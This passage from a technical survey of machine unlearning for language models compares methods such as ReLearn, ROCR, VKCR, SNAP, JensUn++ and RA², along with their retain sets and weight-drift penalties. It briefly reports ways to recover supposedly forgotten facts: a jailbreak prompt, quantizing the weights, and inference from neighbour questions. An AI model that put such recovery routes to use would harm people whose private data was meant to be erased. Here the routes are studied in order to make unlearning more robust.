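|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts, before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Private facts, NPO | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
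| Private facts, ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 4.10 |
| TOFU, before unlearning | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.88 | 4.32 |
| TOFU, NPO | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| TOFU, ReLearn | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.76 | 3.55 |

Models trained with ReLearn forgot somewhat less than those trained with NPO, but they kept far more of the facts they were meant to keep, and their answers were readable. Three volunteers also rated ReLearn highly, with scores out of 5 of 4.30 for forgetting, 4.72 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency. Xu and colleagues found the forgotten facts harder to recover after ReLearn than after the suppression methods. Under a well-known prompt meant to make models ignore their rules, the forgetting rate fell by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO, but rose by 6.9% for ReLearn.

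The relearned model also seems to process the questions normally. In the layer-by-layer test with Carlos Rivera's mailing address, its middle and later layers still produced related words such as "located" and "address", but not the actual address.

On the forgetting test, 12% of the answers about the private facts and 19% of the answers on TOFU failed. Those rates are too high for a privacy method, although a harmless answer can fail by repeating names from the question. Relevance was also lower on TOFU. A vague reply suits a question about contact details, where there is something true and harmless to say, better than a question about a father's profession.

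Vague answers avoid the worst objection to substitutes because they give the reader almost no false information. But they don't fully meet Gu and colleagues' standard, which requires the model to disclose that it no longer has the information. Someone who asks for the name of Peter Parker's aunt and is told that he "grew up close to his family" can't tell whether the model lacks the name or is withholding it, and will probably ask again.

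### Turning one person into another

Training on more kinds of question, as ReLearn does, can't cover every way of asking. Ye and colleagues, in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, change what the model does when it reads the name instead. Their method, *rank-one concept redirection* (ROCR), makes it treat Stephen King as Donald Trump. It involves no training, only a calculated change to the down-projection matrix $W$ of one layer:

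1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model. At the last token of the name, record the average input to the matrix, $k_f$, and the output that the matrix gives for it, $v_f = W k_f$.
2. Do the same with sentences about Trump, and find the difference between the layer's activations for the two men, $h_t - h_f$. The desired new output is $v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$.
3. Change the matrix so that $k_f$ leads to $v_r$, while the outputs for other text stay the same.

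Ye and colleagues' solution to the third step simplifies to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_r - v_f)\,(P k_f)^\top}{1 + k_f^\top P k_f}$$

The matrix $P$ removes every direction that occurs in the layer's inputs for ordinary text, as estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. If an input $k_0$ consists only of such directions, then $P k_0 = 0$ and the edit doesn't change the layer's output for it. AlphaEdit protects other knowledge in the same way.

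For Stephen King, the layer's output moves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to the new value, where $s = k_f^\top P k_f$ measures how much the activation for his name differs from those for ordinary text. With $s = 9$, it moves 90% of the way. If the activation for his name were like those for ordinary text, $s$ would be close to zero and the edit would barely change the output.

The Wikipedia calculation only has to be done once per model. After that, one edit took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. The table shows how far the probability of correct answers fell, in per cent, first for the people to be forgotten and then for the people the model should remember. A negative figure means the probability rose.

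| Form of the question | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71 / 3 | 59 / 7 |
| Fill in the blank | 60 / 8 | 45 / 6 |
| Multiple choice | 24 / 3 | 19 / 2 |
| Spelled out | 29 / 2 | 22 / −3 |

On plain questions in Llama 3, ROCR is stronger and far more selective than refusal fine-tuning, which lowered the two probabilities by similar amounts. NPO lowered some of Mistral's probabilities further than ROCR did, but it did much more damage to answers about the people the model was meant to retain. ROCR's effect still depends on the form of the question.

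The replies are fluent and plainly false. The edited model gave *The Art of the Deal* as Stephen King's first novel and wrote that "Stephen King (later known as Donald Trump)" had lived in Queens at age 11. Ye and colleagues praise such answers as natural, and the answers do hide the true facts. But each one makes a false claim about a real person using details from someone else's life. A reader who knows anything about Trump will also see at once that someone has tampered with the model.

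A less conspicuous replacement would help with that, but it works less well. Ye and colleagues tried four people, and the more famous the person, the better the replacement worked, almost without exception. In order of fame, they were Trump, Apple's Tim Cook, the novelist Haruki Murakami and Augustin Chaho, an obscure writer. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model needs plenty of knowledge about the new person to override what it knows about the old one. The game *Minecraft* also worked quite well, although the model then incorrectly placed Stephen King's childhood in Sweden.

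The same edit can map the name to something other than a person. Mapping it to random noise made forgetting slightly weaker. Mapping it to a vector that Ye and colleagues optimised to produce refusals made forgetting stronger on some kinds of question, especially plain ones, but less consistent across them. For a living person who has asked a company to forget them, the refusal version seems much easier to defend than one that gives them somebody else's biography.

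### False identities that nobody trained

A model can attach a new identity to a target even when the developer only meant to remove the old one. In *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning about an image before answering. They aimed to stop a particular picture from leading the model to private facts about the person in it, though the model could still give those facts in reply to a permitted text question.

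Older methods often removed the facts but left a gap in the reasoning, which the model filled with another name, place or profession. Li and colleagues call this *hallucinated re-association*. They measured it on two sets of images and profiles, most of them fictitious, after unlearning 5% of the profiles. They scored how much private information still appeared in the reasoning (*leakage*) and how much unsupported information appeared there (*invention*). Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

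| Method | Leakage, CLEAR-R | Invention, CLEAR-R | Leakage, MLLMU-R | Invention, MLLMU-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 50 | 36 | 99 | 22 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 21 | 57 | 67 | 56 |
| NPO | 36 | 53 | 87 | 38 |
| R-MUSE | 50 | 37 | 96 | 25 |
| VKCR, Li and colleagues' method | 7 | 18 | 35 | 21 |

All seven older methods in the tests made the models invent more on both datasets. R-MUSE caused the smallest increase, but it also removed hardly any of the private information. The models already invented a fair amount before unlearning, so unlearning made an existing problem worse.

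VKCR trains on the model's own written reasoning. It finds the first point where a private fact or an unsupported claim appears, then trains the model to prefer a continuation that relies only on what the picture shows. The training also suppresses any specific name or fact the model has made up. VKCR then repeats the correction on examples that still fail.

When Li and colleagues removed the part of their method that guards against new false identities, leakage on MLLMU-R stayed at about 35, but invention rose from 21 to 59. Suppressing the private facts alone therefore did not stop the model from making up others. The full method also reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 69 to 59 for people the model should have remembered.

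## Training on closely related questions that should still be answered

Training a model to refuse questions about the target, or to give replacement answers, can make it do the same for people it should remember. To counter this, SNAP added neighbour questions with their normal answers to the training data. Choi and colleagues compare such examples to *hard positives*, questions that look like ones the model should refuse but that it should answer. The term adapts "hard negatives", the almost-right wrong answers that developers use to train retrieval systems.

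### Why general questions are not enough

A small training set for Peter Parker might look like this:

| Question | Reply in the training data | Connection to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Peter Parker's aunt? | A refusal | About him |
| Where did the web-slinging hero of New York go to school? | A refusal | About him, without his name |
| How are Gamora and Nebula related? | They are adoptive sisters. | Same fictional world |
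| Who is Harry Potter's aunt? | Petunia Dursley. | Same wording |
| How often should I feed my dog, Peter Parker? | Twice a day suits most adult dogs. | Same name |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris. | None |

If the developer trains on the two refusals alone, the model can reach a low loss by refusing every question. This is also the easiest behaviour to learn, because the model only has to become more likely to start any reply with "Sorry".

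General chat data, such as the question about France, makes this shortcut fail, but others would still work. The model could refuse everything about comics, or every short question about a character's family, and still get all its training examples right. The question about Gamora and Nebula rules out refusing by subject, the one about Harry Potter's aunt rules out refusing by wording, and the one about the dog rules out refusing whenever the name occurs.

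The push formulas lead to the same conclusion. Training on a normal answer pushes "Sorry" down only weakly when "Sorry" is already unlikely, so once the model reliably answers questions like the one about France, more examples of this kind do little to prevent refusals. As the model learns to refuse questions about Peter Parker, "Sorry" also becomes more likely after the question about Gamora and Nebula, so training on a normal answer to that question pushes "Sorry" down more strongly.

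### SNAP with and without the neighbour questions

Choi and colleagues tested this by leaving the neighbour questions out of SNAP's training data. The figures are percentages:

| Training data | Target questions refused | Neighbour questions answered | Unrelated questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Refusals and neighbour questions | 94 | 96 | 80 |

The perfect refusal score in the top row is meaningless because that model refused practically everything. Adding neighbour questions to the training lowered the refusal score on the target by six points but restored most of the other answers, including those to questions unrelated to Marvel.

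When general data replaced the neighbour questions, the model went back to answering unrelated questions but not neighbour questions. Learning to tell the forgotten subject from its neighbours had largely taught the model to tell it from unrelated subjects too, but learning this easier distinction didn't help with the harder one. As in SNAP's main results, these scores count wrong answers as well as correct ones.

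### ELUDe: choosing neighbours by Wikipedia links

For *OPT-OUT*, Choi and colleagues built a much larger dataset called ELUDe (Entity-Level Unlearning Dataset). Its 20 targets are people with some of Wikipedia's most popular pages, because a model can only forget what it has learned. A neighbour has to meet three conditions:

1. The two people's pages link to each other, and each page mentions the other person at least once.
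2. The neighbour's page is about a person, not a place or an organisation.
3. The page ranks among the ten most viewed over the past three years.

Each of the 20 targets has ten neighbours, but some targets share neighbours, so there are 144 different neighbours in total. The researchers had GPT-4o write as many question-answer pairs as it could from each paragraph of the targets' and neighbours' pages, then removed near-duplicates. This left 15,651 pairs about the targets and 90,954 about the neighbours. They kept a tenth of the neighbour pairs for the final test, so the test questions are new, although the people they cover also appear in training.

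To test the effect of the neighbour questions, Choi and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with only general instructions as retain data. They averaged the results over five methods: gradient ascent, NPO, refusal DPO, "I don't know" fine-tuning and their own method, which adds a penalty on weight change. Forgetting and general benchmark scores were about the same as before, but retain quality was much lower, a loss that a developer who checked only the benchmarks would have missed. The retain score combines neighbour questions with general ones, and the training data included general instructions both times, so most of the loss was probably on the neighbour questions.

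The benefit is sometimes smaller. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) made a similar swap with gradient ascent, replacing a purpose-built neighbour set with general Wikipedia data. The neighbour score fell only from 0.58 to 0.56 with an ordinary retain term and from 0.62 to 0.60 with a KL one. Wikipedia data may be a better substitute than chat instructions because so much of Wikipedia is about people.

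### Linked people, similar people and similar wording

ELUDe treats neighbours as people with a connection to the target. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared this kind of neighbour with two others. Suppose the target is J. K. Rowling and the forget set asks when she was born:

- A **domain neighbour** has the same profession. The question might be on which river Mark Twain worked as a steamboat pilot.
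- An **entity neighbour** has a direct connection to her, like the actress Emma Watson. The question might be about Watson's first lead role.
- A **syntactically similar neighbour** is a question with the same wording about somebody else, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

To find common wordings, they had GPT-4o mask the names and dates in the forget set, and then compared the masked questions $s_1'$ and $s_2'$:

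$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn } s_1' \text{ into } s_2'}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Changing "When was X born?" to "Where was X born?" takes two edits, and the longer question has 17 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/17, or about 0.88. For each group of at least three questions, Chang and Lee filled the pattern with the names of people who weren't in the other sets, and kept only the questions the model could already answer.

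Unlearning did the most damage to answers to questions worded like those in the forget set, and the damage was even greater when the questions also shared a profession or a connection with the target. Similarly worded questions were also the best retain data. Training on them gave the best protection to other questions with the same wording, and it protected questions that shared a profession or a connection with the target at least as well as the usual retain sets did. This is consistent with what Ye and colleagues found, which is that refusal fine-tuning made a model refuse short factual questions almost regardless of whom they were about. How much the wording matters probably depends on how repetitive the forget set is.

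Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, used 20 little-known people as unlearning targets, including the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi. A target's *direct neighbours* are subjects that its page links to, such as Varchi's birthplace, Florence. Its *indirect neighbours* are people in the same profession, such as the historian Leonardo Bruni. They wrote the questions about indirect neighbours in a style similar to the forget set's, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

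Bushipaka and colleagues tested gradient ascent with a retain term, NPO and refusal DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All three methods kept more of the model's other answers when the training used indirect neighbours instead of direct ones. With indirect neighbours, refusal DPO also made the model forget more, while the other two methods made it forget less. But there were 1,144 indirect pairs and only 364 direct ones, and the test included further questions about people in the same professions, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of neighbour helps more per example. They recommend mixing both kinds, although their balanced mixture gave no clear overall improvement.

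Their results on combining the two sets are more useful. They had 98 questions to forget and 1,801 to retain. Many experiments pair them one to one, so each pass through the data uses only 98 retain questions. In their tests, models trained this way had forgotten little after four passes. *Cyclic sampling*, which repeats the forget set until all the retain questions have been used, worked much better. Bushipaka and colleagues then paired each target's questions only with that target's neighbours. Compared with cyclic sampling, this raised the forgetting score by 12% for refusal DPO without reducing utility, but made little difference for NPO.

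Much of cyclic pairing's advantage over one-to-one pairing may come from repetition. In four passes, the model sees each forget-set question more than 70 times with cyclic pairing, but only four times with one-to-one pairing. When Bushipaka and colleagues ran refusal DPO with one-to-one pairing for 100 passes, the model reached a forgetting score of 0.79 and a utility of 0.78.

### SUITE: neighbours at graded distances

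Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that the retain set defines what the model should forget. If nothing in the training data says that the space shuttle *Challenger* existed before its last flight, the model can't know that "forget the Challenger disaster" leaves the shuttle's earlier missions alone. Their dataset, SUITE, has four targets: the Challenger disaster of 1986, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, the legal arrangement that put others in charge of her affairs. Each target consists of 25 facts. For the Challenger disaster, the retain questions include:

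- **Topics at 16 distances.** The nearest tier covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Further out come the Columbia disaster and then other accidents and space missions. The five most distant tiers appear only in the test.
- **The same wording.** One question asks how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres, because the forget set asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart.
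- **The same word.** One question asks for the depth of the Challenger Deep, a trench in the Pacific.
- **General knowledge**, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

They first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a coarser version, with plain questions about the disaster and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5 only. They then tested the models on the full range. JensUn is the method from *Unlearning That Lasts* that trains the reply "No idea", and JensUn++ is their own extension of it. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

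| Method | Other facts about the shuttle | Tiers 1–5, new questions | Tiers 6–15 | Same wording | Same word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44 | 36 | 48 | 36 | 70 | 86 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0 | 14 | 19 | 6 | 42 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 21 | 38 | 26 | 58 | 85 |
| JensUn | 0 | 36 | 43 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 32 | 43 | 36 | 70 | 87 |

General knowledge barely changed except under gradient ascent, while knowledge of the shuttle nearly or completely disappeared. An older style of test reuses the retain questions from training. NPO's score on those questions rose from 28% to 77% because the model had memorised the answers, but its score on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36% to 21%.

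JensUn++ lost nothing on questions that shared the same wording or the same word, although it had trained on neither kind, but it lost everything on questions about the shuttle. This seems to contradict Chang and Lee, who found wording more important than subject, but their entity neighbours were other people, whereas the nearest tier here asks about the same shuttle. Wording also mattered a great deal for gradient ascent, so how far each kind of similarity spreads the damage evidently depends on the training method.

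One of the questions with the same word asked which letter repeats first in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered "L". After coarse training, the JensUn++ model still did, but the NPO model said "C" and the JensUn model replied that the word has no double "l". The RMU model produced "Answer Answer Answer". It reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the word in lower case. These questions are better evidence about the case of the dog called Peter Parker than the multiple-choice tests with "SARS-CoV-2", because they are open-ended and contain the target's own name.

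Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on the full dataset. "Still known" is the percentage of the 25 facts that the model reveals in answer to at least one version of a question, and "retained" is the percentage of all the retain questions that it answers correctly.

| Method | Still known, coarse data | Still known, full data | Retained, coarse data | Retained, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
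| Before unlearning | 100 | 100 | 51 | 51 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 16 | 4 | 24 | 45 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 41 | 40 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 47 | 50 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 46 | 49 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47 | 51 |

Changing the data nearly doubled what gradient ascent retained, a far bigger difference than most changes of method have made. With the new data, NPO instead retained slightly less, though it forgot much more. Better neighbours alone don't explain the improved forgetting, because the full data also contain *reverse questions* about the target, which give the fact and ask which event it belongs to.

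### Protecting the first word of the answer

JensUn++ trains the model to reply "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." On retain questions, it penalises any difference from the original model's predictions:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\, \text{JS}(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{\text{original}}), \qquad w_1 = \frac{1}{2}, \quad w_t = \frac{1}{2(n-1)} \text{ for } t > 1$$

averaged over the retain set. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that cannot grow without limit, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The first token gets half of the total weight, however long the answer is. That addresses the weakness of the usual retain terms, which do little to stop a reply from opening with a refusal. The answer-preservation loss tackles the same problem by comparing whole sentences.

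The prompts for retain questions can also include an earlier question about the target and a refusal. This trains the model to answer a neighbour question just after a refusal, a situation in which Jeung and colleagues found that refusal-trained models often fail. Conversely, some forget examples begin partway through the old answer, so the model learns to break off and refuse.

When a Llama model had to forget all four targets in turn, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts still known and produced no gibberish. Retained answers fell from 53% to 52%. The nearest tier was still the worst affected, falling from 44% to 39%, and from 39% to 29% in a small Mistral model. The four older methods in the comparison left that tier at 17% to 31% in Llama and 12% to 25% in Mistral. On the distant tiers, which the training had left out, JensUn++ lost only about three points in Llama. As with SNAP, training on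 near neighbours also protected more distant topics, so a developer may not need to cover every one.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain–Forget Entanglement* uses two phases of training. The first makes the model forget while protecting less closely related examples, and the second limits the damage to closely related ones.

### Moving the target's activations towards ordinary text

A harmless question can also come close to the target because of the text around it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, call a model's ability to answer such questions *forget-adjacent utility*. If $U_{\text{retain}}$ is the score on ordinary questions and $U_{\text{adjacent}}$ the score on questions whose prompts also contain material from the forgotten subject, the loss is

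$$\Delta = U_{\text{retain}} - U_{\text{adjacent}}$$

For example, after RMU had removed knowledge of hazardous biology from a model, the model still correctly answered "chlorophyll" when asked which pigment makes plants green. But when an introduction mentioning biosecurity came before the same question, it replied "This is a saaaa".

They attribute this to where unlearning sends the model's activations. RMU's random direction may lead into a region that later layers never learned to handle. Harmless questions with similar activations then fail too. Their method, *Retain-Anchored Attraction*, gives the activations a destination:

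1. Run ordinary text through the model, collect the activations at one layer, and keep 5,000 widely spaced ones as *anchors*.
2. For each token of the forget set, find the three nearest anchors $r_j$. The destination is their weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_j r_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is proportional to $e^{-d_j/\tau}$, $d_j$ is the distance to the anchor and $\tau$ is a constant. Nearer anchors count for more.
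3. Train the model to move the token's activation towards that destination. At a higher layer, penalise any change in the activations for ordinary text.

These are the results for the Zephyr model, in per cent correct. RMU-LAT is RMU with extra training to resist attempts to bring the knowledge back.

| Method | Hazardous biology (low is good) | MMLU | MMLU with forgotten material inserted | MMLU after a hazardous question |
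|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| Retain-Anchored Attraction | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

RMU, RMU-LAT and Retain-Anchored Attraction look equally good on hazardous biology and on ordinary MMLU questions. When a hazardous question came before the MMLU question, RMU and RMU-LAT fell to about the level of guessing, while Retain-Anchored Attraction kept three-quarters of the original score. The main reason seems to be that it pulls activations toward the anchors. When Ling and colleagues pushed them away instead, ordinary MMLU stayed at 57.1, but the score after a hazardous question fell to 24.0. With only 512 anchors, the score after a hazardous question was 37.7. The advantage was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where Retain-Anchored Attraction scored 50.6, RMU-LAT 46.9 and the original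 model 73.0.

This method needs only general text, so the developer doesn't have to write neighbour questions. But Ling and colleagues tested it for forgetting hazardous knowledge and books, not people. It also doesn't train the model to give any particular reply, so a developer who wants the model to refuse would have to add refusal training separately.

### Finding neighbours for a new request

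Peter Parker has hundreds of obvious neighbours, but a private person who asks a company to forget them may have none with a Wikipedia page. Bushipaka and colleagues had difficulty finding neighbours even for minor historical figures. Google's search suggestions were often missing or inconsistent, so the researchers used a larger Llama model to name six similar people for each target. The model being trained must also be able to answer some questions about the neighbours, or there will be no normal answers to protect.

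ELUDe's rule of mutual links can miss relevant neighbours even when the forgotten person has a page. Varchi's page links to Florence, but Florence's page doesn't link back, so the rule would leave out Florence even though training on his birthplace is likely to affect answers about the city. ELUDe would exclude Florence anyway, because it accepts only people as neighbours.

The work also has to be repeated for each request. SUITE uses 425 or 450 retain questions to protect the knowledge surrounding just 25 facts, and its tiers needed manual checks. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* notes that a request usually begins with an unwanted output, not with a prepared forget set and retain set, and treats finding the relevant data as the central difficulty.

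Neighbour questions can also teach the model the facts it is supposed to forget. When Bill Gates was the target, Choi and colleagues removed questions about him from the neighbour set. When they checked a sample of ELUDe's retain pairs, 1.7% discussed the target. At that rate, a target with ten neighbours would have about a hundred such pairs. Conversely, 14% of the sampled forget-set questions weren't really about the target, including one that asked for the occupation of Cristiano Ronaldo's mother.

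A neighbour question can reveal a forgotten answer without naming the target, so removing every question that names the target isn't enough. For example, "Who was Ben Parker's wife?" is a reasonable neighbour question, and its answer is May. A user who knows that Ben is Peter Parker's uncle can then work out the name of Peter's aunt, which the model has learned to refuse to give.

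## Keeping the weights close to the original model

Neighbour questions protect the answers that a developer thought of writing down, but nobody can write a question for everything a model knows. A *drift regulariser* is cruder and needs no list. It adds a term to the training loss that grows as the weights move away from their original values:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \mu\, R(\theta, \theta_0)$$

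Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $R$ is a measure of the distance between the original and new weights, and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. SNAP and *OPT-OUT* both include this kind of penalty, with an unusual distance measure.

### Why a small change might be safe

When training changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the change in the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ has an approximate upper limit:

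$$|\Delta \log p(y \mid x)| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x; \theta_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$$

The limit applies to the answers to all questions, including questions that aren't in any dataset. If $\Delta\theta$ is small enough, the model will still answer that Gamora and Nebula are sisters. But the same limit applies to answers about the target, so if $\mu$ is large enough, the model will forget nothing and will still name Peter Parker's aunt.

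The limit is also loose, because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its length. For example, if a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, gives an answer the score $100a + b$, moving $a$ by 0.01 changes the score by 1, while moving $b$ by 0.5 changes it by only 0.5. A distance penalty that treats the two weights alike would penalise the less harmful change more.

Very small changes to a real model's weights can also change its answers. Xu and colleagues recovered some private details from unlearned models by storing the weights in a coarser number format. A drift regulariser may make such recovery easier, because it keeps the unlearned model's weights closer to those of the model that still gave the details.

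### Penalties on weights and penalties on outputs

The simplest choices for $R$ compare each weight with its own starting value. The Euclidean distance squares the differences, adds them up and takes the root, while the Manhattan distance adds up their absolute sizes:

$$R_{\text{Euclidean}} = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}, \qquad R_{\text{Manhattan}} = \sum_i |\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}|$$

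Both have the weakness of the two-weight example. A *Fisher-weighted* penalty tries to correct it by charging more for weights that matter to the retained answers:

$$R_{\text{Fisher}} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \text{average over the retain set of } \left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x; \theta_0)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

In the example, $F$ would be 10,000 times larger for $a$ than for $b$, so moving $a$ by 0.01 would be penalized as much as moving $b$ by 1. This version ignores how weights interact. Including interactions requires a matrix with one entry for each pair of weights, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion weights. Even the simple version requires storing one extra number per weight.

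The KL-divergence retain term ignores the weights and compares predictions:

$$R_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \text{KL}\big(p_t^{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_t\big)$$

averaged over the retain set, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. For small changes it is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, with $F$ now the full Fisher matrix. The Fisher-weighted penalty is therefore a rough substitute for the KL penalty that works only near the original weights.

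A KL penalty measures how much the model's outputs have changed, which is what the developer cares about, but only on the texts in the retain set. A penalty on changes to the weights covers every possible text, but it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one of the same size. Chen and colleagues apply the KL penalty to the model's own replies. They also use the same kind of comparison for forgetting, by training the model on forget-set questions to match a frozen copy that has instructions to abstain.

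### The sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, measures how much work it takes to turn one pile of earth into another. In this case the piles are two collections of weights. For single numbers with equal mass, the cheapest plan is to sort both lists and match them in order. The first-order distance is then the average gap:

$$W_1(\theta, \theta_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_{(i)} - \theta_{0,(i)}|$$

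where $\theta_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of $n$ weights.

An invented network has three weights, originally 0, 1 and 2. One round of training changes them to 0.1, 1 and 1.6. The sorted lists differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.4, so the Wasserstein distance is $0.5/3$, or about 0.17. Another round, also starting from the original weights, swaps the first two.

| New weights | Wasserstein | Euclidean | Manhattan |
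|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

After the swap, the Wasserstein distance is zero because the network still has one weight of 0, one of 1 and one of 2. But suppose the network multiplies three inputs by these weights and adds the results. Its output for the input (1, 0, 0) has gone from 0 to 1, whereas in the first round it rose by only 0.1.

Ignoring order is also useful in other settings. *Constrained Sliced Wasserstein Embedding* (2025) recommends optimal transport, the theory behind the distance, for pooling a set of features into a summary, where the order of the features should make no difference. Order matters for most weights in a network, but a developer can renumber the units inside a layer, along with all the weights going into and out of them, without changing what the network computes. The Wasserstein distance would then correctly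 be zero, while the Euclidean distance would be large. However, a few passes of fine-tuning are unlikely to renumber a layer this way.

The Wasserstein distance can also miss small changes spread over many weights. Suppose a large model's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and training adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. A typical weight moves by about 0.1, but the weights still form almost the same bell curve, now with a standard deviation of 1.005. The second-order Wasserstein distance between the two curves is only about 0.005. Training updates aren't random noise, but the example suggests why a Wasserstein penalty restricts a model less than a Euclidean one.

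Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *SNAP*, describe the goal as just enough change to the weights. They rule out the exact distance for points in many dimensions, because the time for $n$ points grows as $n^3 \log n$ and the memory as $n^2$. Their *sliced* version goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $u$.
2. Project every point onto it, so that each becomes a single number.
3. Compute the one-dimensional distance between the old and new numbers by sorting.
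4. Repeat for other directions and average the results.

Using more directions improves accuracy but takes more time. The Python library routine by Corenflos, Courty and Flamary in *Source code for ot.sliced._sliced_distances* uses 50 by default.

The changes SNAP's penalty can detect depend on what counts as a point, which its formula doesn't specify. If each weight is a point, the points are already one-dimensional, so slicing adds nothing and the swap in the example would incur no penalty. If each row of a weight matrix is a point, projection mixes the weights in a row. The penalty would then normally detect a swap of two weights within a row, but still not a swap of two whole rows.

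### SNAP with and without the penalty

Choi and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral to refuse questions about Peter Parker under different penalties. They also trained Llama with no penalty. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs. The last column is the average of nine general benchmarks.

| Model and penalty | Target questions refused | Neighbour questions answered | Unrelated questions answered | Benchmarks |
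|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, none | 95.0 | 93.1 | 71.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2, Euclidean | 60.8 | 93.7 | 95.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama 2, Fisher | 93.9 | 94.3 | 72.9 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2, sliced Wasserstein | 94.0 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Mistral, Euclidean | 87.0 | 84.1 | 75.1 | 61.2 |
| Mistral, Fisher | 93.6 | 92.9 | 65.9 | 59.3 |
| Mistral, sliced Wasserstein | 95.8 | 90.2 | 70.4 | 59.8 |

On Llama, the Wasserstein penalty raised the share of neighbour questions answered from 93% to 96% and of unrelated questions from 72% to 80%, but lowered refusal on the target by one point. The gain on unrelated questions, about 25 of 300, is probably real but not certain, given only three runs and a standard deviation of four points. Leaving out the neighbour questions had reduced those two shares to 0% and 2%, so the penalty contributes much less to the method than those questions do.

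The penalty didn't raise benchmark scores, which were 53.6 without it and 53.4 with it, compared with 56.0 for the original model. If it had protected the model's general knowledge, one would expect these scores to be higher with it. It seems instead to have reduced needless refusal, which is all that the scores for neighbour and unrelated questions measure.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean penalty restrains the model too much. That fits the results for Llama, which refused only 61% of the target questions but answered nearly all the others. It fits Mistral less well, because the Euclidean penalty did worst there on neighbour questions, where a strongly restrained model should do best. The Fisher penalty made almost no difference to Llama. On Mistral, it did better than the Wasserstein penalty on neighbour questions and worse on unrelated ones. Choi and colleagues also found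 that the Fisher penalty needs a lot of memory.

How far the weights move may matter more when unlearning requests arrive one after another. The first target took four to five passes through the data and later ones only one or two, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the model having already adapted to selective forgetting. Fewer passes should mean less drift per request. But a penalty on distance from the latest model, instead of the original, would let small drifts add up because it would never apply to their total.

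### OPT-OUT: from refusals to NPO

In *OPT-OUT*, Choi and colleagues kept the Wasserstein penalty but replaced refusal training with NPO. Their full method is NPO plus neighbour data, general instructions and the penalty. The released code lets users turn each part on or off separately, and combine the penalty with gradient ascent, refusal DPO or "I don't know" fine-tuning.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the penalty raised forget quality from 82.6 to 87.8 and left retain quality at 46.6. The full method outperformed refusal DPO with the usual retain data, which scored 84.9 on forget quality and 44.9 on retain quality.

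The penalty improved forgetting and had no measurable effect on other answers. This is surprising, because a penalty on moving the weights should make forgetting harder and protect other answers, as it did slightly in SNAP. The penalty may have steadied the training, so that NPO could go further before damaging the model. Or a distance that doesn't depend on order may do little to restrict how NPO moves the weights, in which case the gain comes from some other effect of the extra term. Forget quality and retain quality aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

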